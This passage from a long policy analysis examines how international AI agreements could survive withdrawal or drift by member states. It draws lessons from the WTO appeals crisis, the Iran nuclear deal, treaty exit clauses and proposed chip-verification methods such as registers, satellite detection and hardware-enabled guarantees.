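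In 2020 a group of members including the EU, China, Canada and Brazil set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise in advance to take their appeals to arbitrators. An existing WTO rule lets governments settle a dispute this way if both agree, so the group did not need American consent. The arbitrators gave their first decision in 2022, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and in 2025 they decided an appeal between the EU and China over patents.

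The governments that joined the MPIA therefore still have binding appeals against one another, even against a power as large as China. The United States stayed out, so complaints against it have no binding appeal, and Brazil's membership will not help with the American duties.

At the November meeting Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. It still attends meetings, reports on how it is carrying out old rulings, and defends itself against new complaints. Other governments still use the panels. In July 2026 a panel reported on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and Türkiye and China have since asked for more time to settle. The United States disabled the part of the system it disliked without giving up any of its rights as a member.

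### The nuclear deal after the American exit

In 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and strict limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others lifted sanctions. The negotiators set the limits to keep Iran at least a year away from being able to build a weapon.

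President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. According to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018), he objected in his televised announcement that some of the limits would expire within 10 to 15 years, but did not claim that Iran was breaking the deal's terms. The administration also complained that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. A day later, the head of the IAEA confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (Amano 2018) that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

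The remaining parties stayed in the deal but could not deliver the trade they had promised, because the American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. Daily Sabah's *Iran sticks to nuclear deal IAEA says amid sanctions* (2018) reported that many Western companies had cancelled their plans there by November 2018, although the IAEA found that Iran was still complying. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company to handle payments without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

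On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the American announcement, Iran ordered a halt to some of its commitments. It later enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's cap of 3.67 percent and close to the 90 percent needed for weapons. The American exit is the most likely reason Iran stopped complying when it did, although Iran might have broken the limits eventually anyway. It had kept to them for a year after the announcement, while most of the promised benefits were disappearing. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, also reports that Iran's compliance fell as American sanctions intensified.

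The negotiators had foreseen that a permanent member of the UN Security Council might one day protect Iran. One veto can normally stop the Council from imposing sanctions, so they created a procedure called snapback that reversed the veto's effect. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could then only help to bring the sanctions back. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

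Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. On 26 September a last motion to extend the relief failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next day.

The UN sanctions on Iran have been harder to apply than to restore. Russia calls the snapback illegal. The secretary-general proposed members for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved the nominees; on 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Two weeks later, the United States was pushing for a separate monitoring body, as Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes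 for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. Similarly, in 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, and a group of other states began monitoring them instead.

The inspections have suffered more. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. More nuclear facilities came under attack in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China oppose it.

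In the three months to mid-November, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The IAEA cannot account for the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent that Iran had before the strikes. Iran says it would accept verification as part of a wider agreement, and that the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle.

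The 2015 nuclear deal survives mostly as penalties, which some of the great powers enforce and others reject. Iran lost the trade the deal had allowed and then its enrichment plants, and the Europeans lost the inspections they had tried to save. The United States left partly because the limits would expire too soon. The bombing set Iran's programme back physically, but since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to check where its most dangerous material is.

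### Substitutes and empty posts

The trade substitute worked much better than INSTEX because its members needed only one another. Two governments that want a final ruling can appoint arbitrators whether or not the United States approves. European governments could not offer Iran normal trade on their own, because the companies that would have traded with Iran also needed American customers and banks.

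If the United States left an AI agreement, the agreement would probably split along the same line. The remaining members could still accept each other's safety tests, share incident reports and settle their own disputes. But they could not replace American chips or models. If the agreement had attracted members by promising access to these, the United States could take away its main benefit by leaving. It could also threaten companies that kept cooperating with the remaining members, as it did over Iran.

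Both cases also show that a large power can disable an institution by blocking appointments. The WTO's founders made rulings nearly automatic, and the Iran negotiators did the same for sanctions, but states still had to agree on appointments. This let the United States block the WTO's judges, and Russia and China block the sanctions experts. Russia has similarly used consensus rules to hold up changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export-control lists, according to Wasil and colleagues.

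An AI agreement could guard against this fairly easily by keeping its chief inspectors in office until their successors arrive, as the EU does with its judges, and by continuing the previous year's budget until members pass a new one. A hostile government could still refuse to pay its share or bar inspectors from its territory.

### How states leave and how others remove them

A state may leave the EU by giving notice, and its membership ends after two years unless the parties agree on another date. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. The other members cannot expel a state, so Hungary could stay for as long as it liked.

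The Council of Europe can expel a member for seriously violating its principles, and it expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had announced the day before that it was leaving. The European Court of Human Rights can still judge Russian conduct up to 16 September 2022, but people in Russia can no longer bring complaints there about anything later. Expulsion protected the organisation's reputation, but it did not stop the war, and it harmed the people who most needed the court.

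North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that states can disagree about whether a member has left at all. The treaty requires a departing member to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many members never accepted this, and the United States still treats North Korea as a state in breach of the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but they did not end the programme.

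| Agreement | Notice required to leave | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea claimed to leave in 2003; many states reject the claim |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arms) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002, and the treaty ended |
| Paris climate agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States left, came back and left again |
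| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| European Union | 2 years, unless the parties agree otherwise | Britain left in 2020 |

New START is the closest of these to an AI agreement between two powers. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but it chose to stay in the treaty without participating.

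### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer the text as an illustration and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

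The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for a leading Chinese model of late 2024. It would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. A technical body would run the system day to day.

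An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would sit above that body. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The effect of a veto depends on what the Council is deciding.

Some of the rules would restrain a founder whose goals had changed. A training run large enough to need approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing, so China could stop an American run by withholding a signature. Neither founder could raise the limits alone. Each would also do its own verification, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body collected.

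The United States could, however, block enforcement against itself. The Council would have to approve any challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site on 24 hours' notice), so the United States could veto one on its own soil. It could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement, and any call for sanctions.

A founder could also weaken the agreement by blocking changes to it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for two years while one founder refused to lower the limit, developers could legally train models that would once have needed nine times the limit. The technical body's director could lower the limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft's ban on research into better training methods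 should slow the fall in computation needed, provided both founders still enforce the ban.

The director's post has the same weakness as the WTO's appeal court. The Council appoints the director by consensus for four years and may renew the term once, so one founder could leave the post empty when a term ends. The draft has no rule that keeps the old director in office until a new one arrives. The Council must also agree on the budget by consensus.

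### Who could act against a founder?

The agreement would have no end date. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from nuclear treaties. During those months it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

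A state that left and then worked on superintelligence would face what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party could take these actions on credible evidence, but only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. It would first have to try measures such as sanctions, unless there was no time. It would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to treat the action as aggression, and the Council would review it afterwards.

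This threat is believable against a small country, since both founders could carry it out and few governments would defend the target. If the United States left, the other members would have the legal right to act against it, but only China would have anything like the power to do so. China would have to sabotage or bomb data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States would be in much the same position if China left. Either might risk a cyberattack, but an attack on that scale could start the war the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

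The duty to hand over chips has the same problem. The Council has to approve whoever takes the chips, and a departing founder would keep its seat on the Council during the 12-month notice period. The founder could therefore reject every candidate until the period ended. It might also keep the chips. Once it had left, the other founder would govern the agreement alone unless the Council had admitted new members, which would give every remaining country a reason to leave.

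Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions. The bombing shows that states sometimes use force against a dangerous programme, but it also set back verification, because inspectors lost track of the uranium afterwards. Data centres are easier to find than canisters of uranium and need a great deal of electricity, so a strike might leave less unaccounted for. But the attackers would still need a way to learn whether the target had moved its chips or copied its models, and the target would be unlikely to invite inspectors back.

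The argument for the clause is that governments would accept these risks if they truly believed superintelligence could kill everyone. That may be right, but the threat is needed most when one founding state has stopped believing in the danger. The state that left would see what the attacker considers self-defence as an attack on its industry. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, but these depend on technical checks that still work after trust has gone.

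### Four months or twelve?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how nine earlier treaties end: START (the predecessor of New START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear-weapons ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the two treaties that protect the ozone layer. None of them has criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

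This gap matters more for AI. Nobody expects the world to need nuclear weapons later, but most supporters of a limit on AI want to lift it once development is safe. If the treaty has no agreed test for that moment, a government that has lost interest can claim that the moment has come. Finke proposes to judge any condition for relaxing the limits by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition should track whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
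2. Sovereignty: governments should keep a plausible way out if their assessment changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell when the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: governments will trust a method more if it has worked before.

No candidate does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is a more accurate measure, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. A year without AI accidents is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence about models that nobody has been allowed to build, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

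Finke therefore recommends an initial five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a reasonable way to deal with ignorance, but a government that wants the limits gone could reject every proposal, decline the extension and let the agreement expire. A safer rule would keep the limits in force until the parties agreed to change them, although fewer governments would sign such an agreement.

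Finke suggests four months' notice for individual withdrawal, so that members are free to respond before a country outside the agreement catches up. In Finke's scenario, that country was well behind but now has enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of one of the largest data centres takes 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010.

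The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke worries that members could be trapped in an agreement while an outsider overtakes them, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed. Scher and colleagues worry about the departing member, and want a year to make sure that it cannot build anything dangerous after it leaves.

For an agreement led by the United States and China, 12 months seems the better choice. If an outsider were catching up, both founders would want to respond, and the Council could raise the limits for everyone without anybody leaving. One founder would need to leave alone only if the other refused, perhaps because the outsider was its ally. There may also be more time than Finke's example allows, since Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would take a couple of years to catch up with two founders who had stopped. Four months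 would give the remaining members very little warning, because the departing state could finish a new data centre before it had left.

Even a year's notice helps only if the limits and inspections continue until the last day. The United States and China already have the data centres, so a founder that stopped complying when it gave notice could begin a forbidden training run within days. The case for 12 months would also weaken if building data centres became much faster, or if the members could not reliably see what outsiders were doing.

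### Easy exit attracts members, hard exit holds them

A government deciding whether to join an agreement cannot be sure what it, or its successor, will want in five years. An easy exit makes joining less risky, but it also makes the agreement less valuable to the other members, who must plan for the possibility that the government might leave.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let G be what a state gains from the agreement if it never wants to leave, and p the chance that it will. In that case it loses L for each of the n months it has to wait, and K if it must also give up its chips. The value of joining is then

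V = (1 − p) × G − p × (n × L + K)

The figures below are illustrative, with G = 100 and L = 20. K is 200 when the state must hand over its chips and zero otherwise. A state joins if the result is positive.

| Chance of wanting to leave | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice and loss of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 66 | 46 |
| 20% | 64 | 32 | −8 |
| 30% | 46 | −2 | −62 |

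A steady government joins under any of these rules. One that sees a 30 percent chance of changing its mind joins only if it can leave quickly. Making exit hard therefore keeps out the governments most likely to leave. That would be useful if the others could do without them, but an AI agreement needs the United States, which changes its policies after elections, as it did on the Paris Agreement. An honest American negotiator would probably put the chance of changing course well above 10 percent.

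The last column also depends on whether the state believes anyone would take its chips. A middle-sized country might well believe it and stay out. The United States or China could reasonably expect to keep theirs, so K would be close to zero for them. The duty to hand over chips would then discourage the countries that were easiest to hold to their promises from joining, and have little effect on the two founders. Leaving out the exit clause would not make an agreement permanent either. Finke points out that the general law of treaties still allows withdrawal in some cases, for instance after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. A powerful state would probably decide for itself whether such a change had occurred.

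Heavy penalties for leaving could also encourage a government to stay and obstruct. The United States could leave the WTO with six months' notice, and Russia could have left New START with three months' notice, yet both found it more useful to stay and disable the parts they disliked. If leaving meant losing every large data centre, a government that had turned against the agreement would have an even stronger reason to stay and obstruct it. A long notice period therefore needs accompanying rules that keep inspectors working and posts filled when one founder withholds its consent.

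## Checks that work without shared goals

A rival's satellites can photograph a government's data centres even if that government bars inspectors. Some researchers assume that the parties to an AI agreement will distrust each other, so they look for checks that need as little consent as possible. Verification means the technical and human checks that let one party confirm another's compliance without trusting its word. AI verification focuses on chips because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them.

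### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across several smaller data centres, so an agency that looked only for very large buildings could miss a forbidden project. Factories are easier to watch because there are few chipmakers, and only three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip's serial number and first owner.

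The chips that already exist are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which analysts have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might still be unaccounted for.

Anyone who hid those chips would also have to hide the building that houses them. Researchers measure a data centre's computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual for a building its size, so satellites can usually find it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data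 centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an owner could also build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach the 10²⁴-operation cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 1,000 would take a month, and a cluster of 100 would take just under ten months. Satellites alone therefore could not enforce a limit that low.

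*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes cheaper ways to check that a known chip is still where it should be. In one, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. The check can't locate a chip that is still in a warehouse, and a thief who extracted the key could use another machine to answer from the permitted place.

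An inspector could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. This would disrupt data centres very little, since they already replace faulty chips. No government uses this method yet to enforce export controls.

The United States may soon require some of these checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026, and in November lawmakers were considering it for the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's association had called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip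 Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), notes that the committee's text would accept "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move the chips back before it takes place.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspections need no new technology, but a determined owner can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced missing servers with dummies that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

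Even an accurate count doesn't show what the chips are doing, because the same machines can run an approved model or train a forbidden one. Software can often distinguish the two by analyzing power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative owners, but nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who disguise their work.

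A more demanding method treats computing time like money in an audit. The owner declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. They then check that the declared jobs account for all the time available. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm only 7 million, the missing 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations, and four months of such gaps would add up to more than the draft agreement's cap. The accounts therefore have to be very accurate, and the two sides have to build the trusted data centre.

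Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still need a way to check the recordings against the rules.

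People can reveal violations that technical checks miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use the last three fairly soon, but cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

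Intelligence gathering is especially useful against drift because an agency can do it without the suspected state's permission or a vote of the members. Its findings are hard to share, though. A small country without satellites or spies would have to take the United States' word about China, or China's word about the United States, which is a problem if either has stopped sharing the agreement's goals.

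The table combines the readiness ratings of Ansari, Avellar and Grunewald, and Baker and colleagues with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on satellites.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | Usable now | They need access and many inspectors |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10,000 H100s | They miss small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now or soon | Nobody knows how much they would catch |
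| Location checks by signal delay | About a year away | Stolen keys and chips not yet installed |
| Register of chips and owners | Near-term | Older and smuggled chips |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative owners | Deliberate disguise |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs research | It needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Tampering by the owner |

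Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, a programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Chips that enforce the limit

The most ambitious of these controls are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors and encrypts the data going in and out. Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without revealing the code or the exact number. If someone broke into the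 enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should also resist an attacker who gets through the enclosure.

These records could partly replace trust in a national regulator. A signed record that a model had taken a particular safety test, with its score, would mean the same whoever ran the national testing body. But the record would be only as useful as the test, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models immature.

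*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, compares two kinds of agreement built on this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they have run but do not restrict it, so the parties have to respond to a breach themselves, probably by dropping their own limits. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden work, and no state can change the chips' rules alone.

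### The race model

To compare them, Aarne and Petrie imagine a race between two blocs. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. Let W be the value of winning an uncontrolled race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and q the chance that the bloc that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A bloc does better by keeping the agreement as long as

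W × (1 − d) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent as examples. They base d on a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more, and they set it higher because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. With these numbers, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if q is above 74 percent.

A leading state might well be that confident. If it thought it had an 80 percent chance, racing would pay, unless it also put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. Above a risk of one third, no head start would be worth it. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W.)

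The type of agreement affects q. When chips only report, a bloc that detects a breach can put its own chips to the same use at once, so the first to break the agreement gains little and q stays near 50 percent. Chips that block forbidden uses work well until one bloc secretly finds a way around the lock. Its rival's chips are then still locked, and the rival may be unable to unlock them without the first bloc's signature. The left side of the inequality is 0.74 if q is 55 percent with reporting chips, and 1.15 if q is 85 percent after one bloc gets around the lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only detects breaches would probably be more stable.

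They acknowledge that a verification-based agreement could collapse suddenly, because everyone would own large numbers of unrestricted chips. Blocking would also be safer if a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not find plausible in 2025. The model also treats defeat by a rival as just as bad as catastrophe. Most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe, so the model probably makes racing look less attractive than it is.

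Blocking seems more useful against drift than it is in the model, where the cheating state has already prepared a way around the lock. A government that has merely lost interest in the agreement may have prepared nothing. With chips that only report, it could start a forbidden training run the same day, but with blocking chips it would first have to break the lock or produce unrestricted chips, which would give other states time to respond.

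In the model, even a technical agreement depends heavily on shared beliefs. Suppose an election brings in a government that values winning at 2 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent. Even if the chips and inspections work as well as before, the highest q at which it would keep the agreement falls from 74 percent to 51 percent, so a slight advantage would be enough to make it race.

### When breaking the limits pays

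A simpler calculation separates the speed of detection from the willingness to respond. Let g be what a state gains from each month of head start, m the number of months before the others respond, L the loss they would impose, and r the probability that they impose it. Breaking the limits pays when

g × m > r × L

The following numbers are only an illustration, with g = 10 and L = 100.

| Chance that the others respond (r) | Expected loss | Breaking the limits pays if the response takes more than |
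|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 8 months |
| 40% | 40 | 4 months |
| 20% | 20 | 2 months |
| 5% | 5 | 2 weeks |

Suppose that inspections are infrequent and a response takes ten months. With r at 80 percent, the state would gain 100 by breaking the limits and expect to lose 80, so it breaks them. Better detection then cuts the delay to three months, which reduces the gain to 30, and the state complies. A few years later, the goals of several enforcing governments have drifted and r is down to 20 percent. The expected loss is now only 20, less than the gain of 30, so the state has reason to break the limits again, even though the others would detect it just as quickly.

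Even faster detection could make up for some of this, but the members also need time to agree on a response and carry it out. Hungary's asylum fine came three and a half years after the first judgment, although the violation was already known. If the response required a four-fifths vote in a year of widespread drift, when the odds were one in 800 in the earlier voting example, a head start of about nine hours would be worthwhile. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis covers detection but not what happens next.

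If one power breaks a two-power agreement, its rival can drop its own limits without a vote, so r may be close to 100 percent. But L is small if the offender no longer values the rival's limits.

Blocking chips have an advantage because forbidden work brings no head start while the lock holds. That makes g zero, so the other states' willingness to respond doesn't matter. But if one state breaks the lock, the others may need months to free their own chips. With a delay of ten months, the gain would be 100, and even an 80 percent chance of a response would not deter that state.

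### Who signs the next limit?

Even very good hardware would not make shared goals unnecessary. A chip applies whatever limit its owners' governments have set. Governments still have to decide when better training methods have made that limit too loose, and they may no longer want to once their goals diverge.

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme divides control among a few major states or blocs, which they call approvers. Each has a secret key, and chips accept new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Rules expire after perhaps three months, which forces owners to install the latest version. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some of them can extend the old ones. The number of signatures needed for an extension determines what a drifting approver can do, as this example with three approvers shows.

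| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | What drifting approvers could do |
|---|---|
| One | One could block stricter rules and keep the old ones in force indefinitely |
| Two | Two could refuse an extension unless the third met their demands |
| Three | One could threaten to shut down everyone's chips |

An approver could also sign a stricter limit in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, and that the signing devices could number every approval so that no approver could sign two conflicting ones. An owner could still claim to have lost some chips and run them in secret under the old rules.

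Divided control offers no protection if the approvers' goals all change in the same way. Two governments that no longer wanted the limit could sign a looser one, and chips around the world would accept it. They could also sign a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in a third country. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no clear mechanism could guarantee neutral rules, and that rules restricting future rules would be hard to write. They suggest always allowing small groups of chips to run anything, which would protect ordinary users but not a country that wanted to build a leading model. Ansari expects importing countries to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states switch off the importers' computers.

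### Published designs and shared factories

States would also need to trust that the guarantee processor had no hidden backdoor. Aarne and Petrie recommend publishing its design and code so that every government can examine them. Open projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, offer a starting point. Publication may not be enough, because experts have long suspected the American NSA of putting subtle weaknesses into published encryption standards. The states could instead design the device together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Every operation would then pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

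The factory could still build something other than the published design. Inspectors from each bloc could watch production and take apart one finished device in every thousand. They would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered device if a cheat had altered 1,000, but only about a 1 percent chance if the cheat had altered ten. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against secretly freeing enough chips to train a large model, but poorly against stealing a model, which might take only one altered device.

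All of this depends on the few companies that make advanced chips. A state that can make its own could leave out the guarantee processor, and no software update would stop it. China is investing heavily in making its own advanced chips, and Ansari warns that the industry may become less concentrated before the new hardware is ready.

The millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of these chips, with inspections, and a recall of as many as possible for refitting. They would probably exempt gaming chips, which are too numerous and scattered to recall. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one version of the processor that fits existing chips.

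As algorithms improve, all the remaining gaps become more serious. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help the owners of the most computing power, who will stay ahead and can develop defences against everyone else. That assumes the owners still want to use their lead for protection. Such a lead also does little for an agreement meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, about 1,100 hidden chips could in two years do work that takes 10,000 today, and satellites would probably miss them.

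## Readmitting a state after its government changes

In both EU cases, voters removed the drifting government. The EU then had to decide when to lift its sanctions, what proof to ask for and who should judge it. Under the treaties, the Council can revoke a suspension of voting rights by qualified majority. But the treaties contain no procedure for closing a case on which the Council has never voted, and it had not voted in either Article 7 case. The Commission had more control over the withheld money, because it had blocked most of it on its own authority.

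### Poland: released on a plan

Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority on 15 October 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. Early in 2024, his government presented an action plan for restoring independent courts. According to Maurice, the Commission unblocked the €137 billion in frozen funds and closed the Article 7 procedure because of that plan and some changes the previous government had already made. The plan was comprehensive, but its success depended on people who opposed it.

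Tusk's coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes there, or 276 if every member votes, and amending the constitution takes two-thirds. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could therefore block any law on the courts. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025 with the same party's support, could do the same. His term is due to run until 2030.

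The new government did what it could without their signatures, joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and acknowledging that EU law takes precedence over national law, which the packed Constitutional Tribunal had disputed. The institutions changed much less. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that neither the tribunal nor one of the Supreme Court's chambers was an independent court, yet in April 2026 both were still unreformed. About a third of serving judges, and 60 percent of those on the Supreme Court, had obtained their posts through a judicial council that the Court of Justice considers unlawfully constituted. Maurice thinks one can argue that the "clear risk" behind the Article 7 case never went away.

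### Hungary: faster reform by harsher means

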